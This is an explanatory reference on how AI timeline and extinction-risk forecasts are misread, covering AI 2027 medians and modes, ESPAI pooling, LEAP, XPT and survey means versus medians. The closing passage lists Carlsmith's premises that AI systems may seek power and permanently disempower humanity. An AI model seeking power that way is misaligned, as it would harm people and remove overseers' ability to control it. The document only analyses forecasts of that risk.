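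The same post contains several other dates that a hurried reader might quote as the forecast, though none of them is the authors' overall view. In the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7-times speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. One simple extrapolation gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its parameters, and another gives mid-2028.

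凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix about a former OpenAI researcher revising an earlier view, correctly compares forecasts for the same milestone: even odds before 2029, then "likely" in 2027. But according to the page's summary line, which search engines and social media display, the forecast moved forward by five months. That figure comes from comparing reality with the scenario, not the new forecast with the old one. AI was speeding up research by an amount that the scenario reached only five months later.

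Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on the American site Defense One, has "as soon as next year" in its headline. The headline doesn't compare two years, so it avoids the January mistake. But it also gives no probability, and "may arrive as soon as" would be true of either a 5% chance or a 60% one.

The old error reappeared in October 2026, nine months after the correction. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published on a minor news site, reported that Kokotajlo had revised a "median AGI timeline" from 2027 to 2034. The word "median" is wrong for both numbers. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 in February 2025 and was 2030 by November, and 2034 appears nowhere in the project's record of Kokotajlo's medians. This error is harder to spot than the one in the January articles, which didn't name the statistic, so a careful reader could have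 asked which one was meant. The story was also out of date, because Kokotajlo's forecasts had by then shortened twice.

### Stories told in most likely steps

Scenarios themselves are also prone to error, because a story that always takes the most likely next step tends to finish too early.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, one after another. Each step is most likely to take 3 months but takes 5 on average, because it can overrun by a year but can't finish more than 3 months early. A writer who gives every step its most likely length gets a scenario that lasts 30 months. The expected length is 50 months, because the average total is the sum of the steps' averages, and the same rule doesn't generally hold for most likely values.

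If the steps are independent and lognormal, the most likely total is about 47 months, not 30, and the chance of finishing within 30 months is below 1%. For the whole story to finish on the writer's schedule, time saved on some steps would have to cancel nearly every overrun on others, and each step can save only a month or two.

The result depends heavily on the steps being independent. If one underlying cause made all ten steps fast or slow together, the most likely total would be 30 months, with a 28% chance of finishing by then, and the mean would still be 50 months. Real AI progress probably lies between these cases, because cheap computing power would speed up many steps at once, while a failed training run might delay only one.

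*AI 2027* took its year from Kokotajlo's median rather than by adding up steps. Its story was written one period at a time, though, and Lifland recognised a related problem when talking to AXRP. If some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely course for the month will never include it. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, however, the chance of at least one such event is 63%. Lifland thought the team had tried to allow for this but probably had not gone far enough.

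Leaving out surprises of that sort makes a scenario too smooth, but it doesn't by itself make the dates too early, because surprises could speed AI up as well as slow it down. The bias towards early dates comes from the lopsided spread of times each step could take, and it affects any plan or scenario whose author asks only "what probably happens next, and how long does that usually take?"

### Why two medians do not subtract

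Subtracting the median year for one milestone from the median year for a later one doesn't generally give the median gap between them, though readers often do this to find how long the second will take after the first.

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, examines whether Metaculus users contradicted themselves. Their median forecast was April 2026 for weakly general AI and January 2031 for general AI, a difference of about 57 months. On a separate question about the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, the forecast was 25.82 months.

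They need not have been. Imagine one perfectly consistent forecaster who sees three equally likely futures:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | year 1 | year 9 | 8 years |
| Future B | year 3 | year 5 | 2 years |
| Future C | year 10 | year 12 | 2 years |
| Median | year 3 | year 9 | 2 years |
| Mean | year 4.7 | year 8.7 | 4 years |

Subtracting the median dates gives 6 years, but the median gap is 2 years. The median date for weakly general AI comes from one possible future and the median date for general AI from another, so the difference between them is not the gap in any future the forecaster considers possible. The difference between the mean dates does equal the mean gap.

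A commenter on the post made this point about medians, and others offered more ordinary explanations. Different people may have answered the different questions, some may have forgotten to update old forecasts, and too few forecasters may have been motivated to correct a real inconsistency. The post's author was also unsure whether the direct question used the same definition of weak AGI. The headline numbers don't show how much each explanation contributes, so the 31-month discrepancy is poor evidence that Metaculus users were incoherent, and 57 months is a poor estimate of the time between the two milestones.

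The same mistake is possible with the AI Futures forecasts. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's medians were late 2029 for an automated coder and December 2030 for AGI. Only a direct forecast of the gap can safely show how much time Kokotajlo expected between the two, because that may differ from the roughly one year between the medians. Subtracting Kokotajlo's old AGI median from the new one is fine if the result is used only to describe how far the median moved.

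### Did the title invite the misreading?

A group that puts a year on the cover of its forecast should expect people to take that year as its prediction. Critics have made this complaint since the forecast was launched, and some add that if 2027 passes uneventfully, the public will dismiss the group and its warnings along with the date.

In its January correction, the AI Futures Project said that comparing old modes with new figures was wrong "but tricky", because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". A reporter who wanted to compare medians in early January would have had to find the old one in a launch post or a social media thread. The project has since published the full history and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. Kokotajlo has also said, with hindsight, that *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been a better title for *AI 2027*.

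They concede less about the choice of year. Lifland thinks it is fine to build a scenario around the mode if the mode falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. Alexander's launch post gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028, and the website stated at the top left that its default dates used Lifland's inputs. The authors also wrote to each publication about the errors, and one replied, denying that anything was wrong.

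The title and the missing medians explain why reporters compared a mode with something else, but not how Inc moved the date for the end of humanity forward by three years, or why four outlets gave Kokotajlo a colleague's dates. If the scenario was as fast as Alexander suggested, there was about a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast. That is enough to satisfy Lifland's rule, but it also means the authors chose a title they thought would probably look wrong by the end of 2027.

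## Survey timelines: pooled years and the typical expert

Academic papers that take a date for human-level AI from the 2023 ESPAI survey usually give 2047. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average of the researchers' probabilities reaches 50% in 2047, but the median researcher's year was somewhat later.

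### How 1,714 answers become one year

Each respondent gave three points on a curve. About half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The others received three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and gave a probability for each. To clean the data, Grace and colleagues changed "2033" to 10 when someone wrote it instead of a number of years, dropped answers in which the probability fell over time, and changed "never" to 100 million years.

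The next step is to fit a gamma curve to each person's three points. For example, the median answers to the version with fixed probabilities were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53, so it would be a good fit for a researcher who gave those answers.

Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the survey for AI Impacts in 2024, found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. But when Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed.

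In the last step, pooling, Grace and colleagues averaged the heights of all the curves for each future year. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. They did the same with 774 answers about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and that curve reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116.

The raw answers about tasks show how far the pooled year is from the median researcher's:

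| Version of the question | Averaged curve reaches 50% | Median researcher reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities given, respondents name years | 17 years (2040) | 20 years (2043) |
| Years given, respondents name probabilities | 34 years (2057) | 40 years (2063) |
| Both versions pooled | 24 years (2047) | not asked |

In both versions the pooled date is earlier than the median researcher's, by three years in one and six in the other. The wording of the question matters more than the pooling rule. Respondents got their version at random, so the two groups should hold much the same beliefs, yet their median dates are twenty years apart. "The typical expert's year" is hard to define when it moves that much with the wording. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the pooled date by 69 years, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Of the 20 citing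 papers that Adamczewski checked, only seven gave either date, and six of those gave only the date for tasks.

Grace and colleagues call 2047 the "median year", which is true of the averaged curve, but Longterm Wiki mislabels it the "expert median". Grace and colleagues also refer once to "the mean 50% prediction". Taken literally, that phrase would mean the average of the years people named for a 50% chance, which is a very different number.

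### A mean of 784,000 years

Adamczewski's tables give the mean and median of the raw answers from people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance. For all tasks, the median answer is 20 years and the mean is 1,310. For all occupations, the median is 70 years and the mean is about 784,000.

The enormous mean comes from a few people. About half of the 774 respondents on occupations were asked this version of the question, so three answers of "never", each counted as 100 million years, would raise the mean to roughly 775,000 years. Nobody can have answered "never" to the 50% question about tasks, because one such answer among 875 would have raised the mean by 114,000 years. At 90%, the mean for tasks is 457,000 years, which is what four answers of "never" would produce. If "never" were counted as a billion years instead, these means would be about ten times as large.

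The 2022 survey replaced "never" with the largest number any other respondent gave, so comparing mean years between the two surveys would measure a change in data cleaning. The pooled curve avoids this problem because a researcher who says "never" contributes a probability of about zero to every date that matters, and with 1,714 respondents no single person can move the average by more than 0.06 percentage points.

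### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

One can combine a set of curves by fixing a year and combining the probabilities people give it, as ESPAI does, or by fixing a probability and combining the years at which each person's curve reaches it. The choice matters a great deal when combining by averaging.

The three forecasters from earlier in this reference, whose lognormal forecasts have medians of 5, 10 and 60 years and a σ of 1, give these results:

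| Rule | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities at each year | 2.4 years | 13 years | 105 years |
| Average the years at each probability | 6.9 years | 25 years | 90 years |
| Take the median, in either direction | 2.8 years | 10 years | 36 years |

Averaging the years forecasters give for any probability gives the one with the longest timeline most of the influence, because years have no upper limit. Averaging their probabilities for a given year limits each forecaster's influence, since no probability can exceed 100%.

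The median gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities for each year or over years for each probability. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but had not written down a proof. For any year and probability, such as 2050 and 30%, a researcher gives at least a 30% chance by 2050 exactly when that researcher's 30% date is 2050 or earlier. If most researchers meet one condition, the same people meet the other, so the median probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when the median 30% date is no later than 2050. (With an even number of researchers, the rule for splitting the middle pair can leave a small gap between the curves.) This argument only counts the researchers on each side of a threshold, so it doesn't extend to the mean, which also depends on how far from the threshold they are, and distances in years don't match distances in probability.

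Forecasting researchers often recommend the geometric mean of odds, which converts each of n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. It is sensitive to confident answers. If one forecast is 10% and the other falls from 1% to 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%, while the plain average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. Adamczewski could not use it on ESPAI because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the pooled result zero regardless of the other answers. Trimming the extreme answers avoids the problem, but the result then depends on the cutoff. In Adamczewski's informal comparison, the plain average behaves roughly like the geometric mean of odds after every forecast is trimmed to between 10% and 90%, which is heavy trimming for a survey that asked half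 its respondents about 10% and 90% dates.

### Why the median curve is narrower

Adamczewski used the median for the reanalysis and also merged the answers on tasks and occupations, with equal weight for each. The results look quite different from the published ones:

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis: both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Original method: tasks, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
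| Original method: occupations, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

(The original paper gives 2116 for occupations, so this reconstruction is six years off at the midpoint.)

Treating 2073 as the corrected version of 2047 would be a mistake. Adamczewski rated the four changes in the reanalysis separately, with "very high" confidence that showing the range of responses was an improvement, "moderate" confidence in merging the two questions, and "very low" confidence in using the median. The median was chosen for convenience, because it gives one answer in both directions, and Adamczewski called the average a reasonable option too. The reanalysis also merged the questions, so the table can't show how much of the 26-year shift comes from the pooling rule.

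In the raw answers about all occupations within 20 years, the median probability was 2% and the mean was 12.3%. A minority gave fairly high probabilities, which raise the mean but not the median. At late dates, most respondents are nearly certain, but a few are not, and their answers lower the mean. The median curve therefore starts lower and finishes higher than the mean curve, so its probability is concentrated in fewer years.

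In the example with three forecasters, the chances of arrival within 36 years are 98%, 90% and 30%, so the median is 90% and the average is 73%. The gap can be much larger when a group is polarised. If 51 researchers are certain that AI will arrive within ten years and 49 are certain that it won't arrive this century, the average chance of arrival within ten years is 51% and the median is 100%. Adamczewski found a similar split in ESPAI, where answers about full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%.

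The median curve fairly describes the middle of the group but leaves out most of the disagreement, so a reader who takes its width as a measure of "how uncertain experts are" will overestimate their confidence. On the published chart of the averaged curve, the shaded 95% band shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, not because researchers had come to agree. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

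### Setting a survey beside a model

A model's distribution normally covers all the uncertainty its author could think of, including about which theory is right. The best-known example is the biological-anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra based the estimate on six comparisons with biology, then worked out when somebody could afford that much computing. Cotra's best-guess inputs gave an 8% chance by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

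Interpolating between those points gives the model a 20% to 80% range from the later 2030s to just after 2100, or about 65 years. The same range is 55 years wide in Adamczewski's median curve and 79 years wide in the averaged curve for tasks, so the researchers look more certain than the model when the median is used and less certain when the average is used. The average is the better match because it treats disagreement between researchers much as disagreement between theories is treated in a model.

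Grace and colleagues compare only the midpoints. They set their 2047 estimate beside the median years of several models, which range from 2052 for the biological anchors model to later than 3000 for a model based on insights. These are all medians of full distributions, so the statistics are comparable. As Grace and colleagues point out, though, the events are not quite the same, because an AI could transform the economy without being able to do every task.

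The comparison gets more tangled when a group's forecasts become a model's inputs. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made long-range forecasts. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' answers into it. What went in were medians across 31 or 32 people:

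| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' medians |
|---|---|---|
| Time for computing prices to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

The halving and doubling times are calculated from the group's medians for 2024 and 2050, so they may not match the trend any one forecaster expected. The tournament had no forecasts of the amount of computing needed, and Hadshar kept Cotra's full distribution for it.

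The model gave a probability for each year: about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Hadshar translates this into a median date of about 2090. (Hadshar's companion post, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), says about 2080.) The result combines a median-parameter run for the price and spending trends with someone else's distribution for the requirement. Running the model once per forecaster and taking the median of the results could give a different date. Hadshar also reports a range from about 2065 to after 2100, which comes from the 90% confidence intervals around the group's median inputs. Readers can easily mistake this for the range of the forecasters' opinions.

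The tournament produced two other dates, 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. These are the medians of the forecasters' direct answers about when they expected a single AI system to pass a four-part test, which included a two-hour Turing test and learning an Atari game. A reader could mistake these dates for outputs of the model, but no model was used to produce them.

The superforecasters' own view also differed from the model's output. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with 35% from the model. Part of that gap comes from the survey's definition, which required a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. But Hadshar also thinks the forecasters would probably have rejected the model's assumptions. Writing that "superforecasters expect transformative AI around 2090" therefore attributes to them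 a date they never gave and that their direct answers contradict.

The inputs also went out of date quickly. By mid-2023, the most expensive training run had cost more than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024. Cotra's faster trends were also too slow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 check against real data found that the model had underestimated the yearly growth in effective computing power.

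### Comparing surveys from different years

ESPAI has pooled its answers in the same way since its first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, averaged individual probabilities that AI would outperform humans at all tasks, and the average reached 50% after 45 years. The dates from the three surveys, 2061, 2060 and 2047, are therefore comparable, except that the 2023 survey had a wider pool of respondents. Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference.

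An earlier survey used a different rule, the median response. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned 170 people working in AI in 2012 and 2013, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives their median dates for high-level machine intelligence as 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The matching ESPAI figures are the median answers to the version with fixed probabilities. In 2023 those were 2028, 2043 and 2073, so the midpoint was only three years later than it had been a decade before. Someone who compared 2040 with the 2016 survey's 2061 instead might conclude that experts had become far more cautious within a few years. Even the comparison between medians is rough, because Müller and Bostrom's sample was different and only 29 of the 170 were leading experts in the field.

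These surveys are out of date, and the 2023 answers predate almost everything that current models can do. AI Impacts ran a fourth ESPAI in 2024, and its *FAQ* said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

The most substantial newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. Unless otherwise stated, its headline figure is the median of the experts' individual 50th percentiles, so "the median expert" is an accurate label for it, though it was not for ESPAI's 2047.

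The phrase "median expert" can mislead when several percentiles appear together. The panel's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, and the median of the experts' 25th percentiles was 9%. Murphy and colleagues write that the median expert gives a 75% chance of at least 9%. The 18% and the 9% may come from different experts, so the "median expert" may not be a single person.

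Murphy and colleagues also publish pooled distributions, which combine each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement among experts. Across their questions, 49% of the total variation came from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from differences between forecasters, so the typical expert's own range leaves out about half of the variation.

For two questions with several categories, the panel reports averages, because averaged probabilities still add up to 100% and medians may not. Murphy and colleagues first misdescribed one of these averages, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the best match, so the 23% is an average forecast of a vote share. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, the average would still be 23%,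 even though no expert had assigned a 23% probability to any outcome.

The panel's newest dates for AGI come from a wave held in April and May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047, which coincidentally matches ESPAI's. All these dates assume that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, a condition given in the post's text but not in its heading. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance.

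Removing the condition moves the 50% date later, to around 2057 or 2058. With an 80% chance overall, the unconditional forecast reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, halfway between its 50% and 75% points. The estimate is rough because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers and may come from different experts.

Comparing LEAP's 2050 with ESPAI's 2047 therefore gives almost no evidence about whether experts have changed their minds since 2023. LEAP's figure is a median of individual answers, is conditional on AGI arriving this century, and covers only non-physical work. ESPAI's is the midpoint of an averaged curve, is conditional only on science continuing without major disruption, and covers every task. Better evidence comes from a question that LEAP asked the same people twice, about AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among experts who answered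 both times, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the share whose most likely level was 8, "technology of the century", rose from 38% to 53%.

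## Survey estimates of extinction risk: median, mean and share of respondents

Suppose five researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5%, and the mean is 15.6%, which is higher than four of the five answers. The share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more is 40%. Answers in surveys of AI researchers are skewed in roughly this way, and people who report on them have mixed up all three figures.

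The mean is so much higher because someone who disagrees with a 5% estimate can go at most 5 points lower but up to 95 points higher. Estimates of arrival dates are lopsided in the same way. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. When the median is near 50%, answers have about equal room on both sides, and the gap can disappear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event, surveyed audience members' median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%.

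### What the 2023 survey found

ESPAI included four questions about extinction. Each respondent received one of the first three below at random, and nearly everyone also answered the fourth.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
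| The first question, but within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

In the last question, respondents had to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that not every researcher takes this as given. The assumption matters when comparing rows, because the last row's 5% is conditional on it and the first three rows' figures are not.

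The means are about two to three times the medians. On the first question, the lower half of respondents answered 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the 16.2% mean, and the upper half must average at least 27%. Grace and colleagues also report that the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points, so the upper quartile is at least 19%. At least a quarter of respondents were therefore above the mean, but at least 53% answered below 10%, so "the average researcher sees a 16% risk" would describe this group poorly.

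One weakness of the median is that it moves in jumps, because people favor round numbers. The median was 5% for extinction from AI in general and 10% for extinction through loss of control, even though the second is one form of the first and so can't be more likely. The share of respondents answering 10% or more differed by only about four percentage points between the two questions, but that was enough to double the median, while the mean rose by only a fifth.

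A median can also stay the same when answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean on the last question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. These falls don't establish that researchers became less worried, because the mean on the first question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022.

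### How 5% was misreported

IT Brew, a news site for technology workers, wrote that experts gave "an average estimate of 5%" for the chance of extinction. That figure was the median, and the mean was about three times as high. A reader who takes 5% for the mean could compare it with the Harvard audience's mean of 50.5% and conclude that the audience's mean was ten times the researchers'. It was about three times as high, though the audience's median was ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports both pairs, and adds that the audience had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different question more than two years later.

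Other reports confused a probability with a share of respondents. Saying that "5% of researchers think AI will wipe out humanity" is different from saying that researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5%. If 5% of researchers were certain of extinction and the rest ruled it out, the mean would be 5% and the median would be zero.

The Independent's short video *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* gets both the group and the threshold wrong. Its text says that 48% of participants saw "a 5 per cent chance" of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. In fact, 48% is the share who gave *at least* a 5% chance among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Among all respondents, the share was 58%. Gizmodo got the group right but wrote that roughly half of these optimists gave extinction "a non-zero possibility". That makes the finding sound much weaker,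 and a non-zero answer was also more common, with 64% of all respondents giving some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

Scientific American's wording was better because it spelled out what the median means: "Half of respondents predicted a probability of 5 percent or more." The Washington Examiner headline *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* keeps "or greater" but leaves out "half", so readers could take it as a view that all the researchers shared.

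Even the survey's own report misstates the threshold in one passage. Grace and colleagues write there that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or disempowerment, although they give the threshold as at least 10% in their abstract and chart. "At least" must be correct, because the 51.4% comes from the question about loss of control, where the median answer was exactly 10%. If more than half of those respondents had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too. The wrong wording remains in the journal version of October 2025, and IFLScience, a popular science site, quoted it.

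One forum post about the 2022 survey first stated that "median 10% believe" AI would cause extinction. After a commenter objected, the author changed this to say that 48% of respondents saw "a median 10% chance", which is meaningless because each respondent gave one number. The author eventually wrote that 48% gave at least a 10% chance. The confusion probably arose because two different questions had produced similar figures. On the long-run outcome, 48% of respondents answered 10% or more, while the median answer on loss of control was 10%.

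Academic authors also mistake a probability for a share of respondents. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) says of an ESPAI survey that the median expert answered 2061 and "10% answered 2026". The 10% was the probability of arrival by 2026 in the pooled forecast, not the proportion of experts who named that year.

### Counting who mentions extinction

In a newer survey, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers by topic. The team did not ask for a probability. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not", Karanam reports that only 3% were most worried about an existential threat and presents the result as a corrective to media hype.

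In the full table, 3.4% of the 3,718 answers, from about 126 people, mention existential risk. The percentages for all topics add up to about 137% because one answer could be counted under several topics. What counts as "existential risk" also depends on the coding. Separate categories cover alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these would make up at most 12% of answers, and less if some people mentioned more than one.

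Even the right share can't be compared with ESPAI's 5% median, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is happening already. Of 11 possible problems, ESPAI's respondents were most often concerned about the spread of false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. Yet 58% also gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

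The London result is good evidence that few AI researchers think of extinction first. Finding out how many consider it a serious possibility requires asking them about it, as ESPAI did, but the question also prompts people who might not have raised the idea themselves.

A yes-or-no question produces a third kind of share. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. One respondent may call a 1% risk plausible while another uses the word only for risks of 20% or more, so the 36% can't be converted into a median or mean probability.

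### Surveys of AI safety researchers

People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, surveyed people working on long-term AI risk. About 117 people received the survey and 44 replied, according to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023). One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended.

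Another survey's organisers posted their results in the comments under Bensinger's survey. They wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers and received 75 responses.

| Survey and question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger: much worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| Second survey: existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Second survey: the same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |

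The median in Bensinger's survey was three times the median in the other survey, but a reader who compared Bensinger's median (30%) with the other survey's mean (23%) might conclude that the two groups nearly agreed. The other survey's lower median is also surprising, because its definition included deliberate misuse of AI, which should have produced higher numbers.

Question format may explain part of the gap. Bensinger asked for a probability without listing options. The second survey listed 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested to respondents that low answers were normal.

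The other likely explanation is who answered. At least five of Bensinger's 44 respondents worked at MIRI, and their mean estimate was 80%. Excluding them and everyone who didn't name an employer lowers the mean from 40% to 28%, but the median only from 30% to 26%. In a survey this small, a few colleagues who share a strong view can change the mean a lot. Among the OpenAI staff who replied, the mean was about 21% and the median was 26%, so the mean isn't always higher, even for a risk well below 50%.

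Neither survey's result can be compared directly with ESPAI's 5%, even when both figures are medians, because a "drastically" worse future includes cases in which humanity survives and keeps control but wastes most of its potential.

### Which figure belongs in the headline?

The XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, used medians as its headline figures. Hadshar gives its estimates of the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The tournament's report explains the choice of medians on pages 20 to 22, and the forecasts also provide a strong reason for it. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but in the first round one superforecaster answered 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer would add a quarter of a percentage point to the mean, about 2,500 times the median, so the mean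 would mostly reflect one person's opinion.

Among all tournament participants who gave a nonzero answer, the mean yearly risk of extinction from AI up to 2100 was about nine times the median. On ESPAI's main question, the mean was three times the median. The lower a group's typical estimate, the more easily a few high answers can dominate the mean.

The organisers later checked the forecasts that had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. This is good evidence for combining forecasts, but weaker evidence for preferring the median to the mean. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and on those, the lower of the median and the mean scores better.

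There is a good case for using the mean to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction. A funder with no reason to trust one of the five researchers more than another should use the average of their probabilities, 15.6%. If the most worried researcher had said 11% instead of 60%, the average would be 5.8%, and work that reduced the risk by a given fraction would be worth little more than a third as much. The median is 5% in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference, which matters to the funder if the most worried researcher may be right.

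Flaws in a survey can also affect the mean and median differently. Critics of ESPAI often say that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts replies that the median stays at 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This reply supports the median more than the mean. About a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject. If they gave an average estimate of 50%, removing them would lower the mean on the main question from 16.2% to about 12% but hardly change the median.

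Another complaint, for which there is some evidence, is that people write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. If every ESPAI respondent who answered below 10% meant almost zero, the median would fall to almost zero, but the mean would still be above 13% because most of it comes from people who gave large numbers.

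Giving every respondent equal weight is a judgment, and it can matter more than the choice of statistic. The XPT scored its participants partly on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. The fifth of AI experts who did best at this gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction risk by 2100, against 3% for all the AI experts. A funder who trusted that measure of skill would cut the estimate by more than 90% while still using the median. But the top fifth consisted of five people, and nobody yet knows whether skill at predicting colleagues' forecasts carries over to predicting events as far off as 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the track record so far gives little reason to favour either the higher or the lower estimates.

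Comparing the XPT with ESPAI is simpler if both figures are medians. The closest ESPAI question, about the next 100 years, had a median answer of 5%. The XPT's AI experts had a median of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%, so the surveys give no clear sign that the two groups disagree. The events also differ, since ESPAI counted permanent disempowerment and the XPT did not. Someone who compared ESPAI's mean of 14.4% with the XPT's median of 3% would see a nearly fivefold gap and might conclude that published researchers are much more worried than the XPT's experts.

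## Risk models that multiply probabilities, set against survey medians

Surveys usually ask people for a single probability of extinction. A risk model instead splits the path to catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 Open Philanthropy report on power-seeking AI is the standard example of a risk model that multiplies probabilities. Its six premises are that, by 2070, (1) people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand their own situation; (2) they will have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth deploying; (4) some of these systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity;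 and (6) the result will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the future's value. Carlsmith's own probabilities multiply to 5%.

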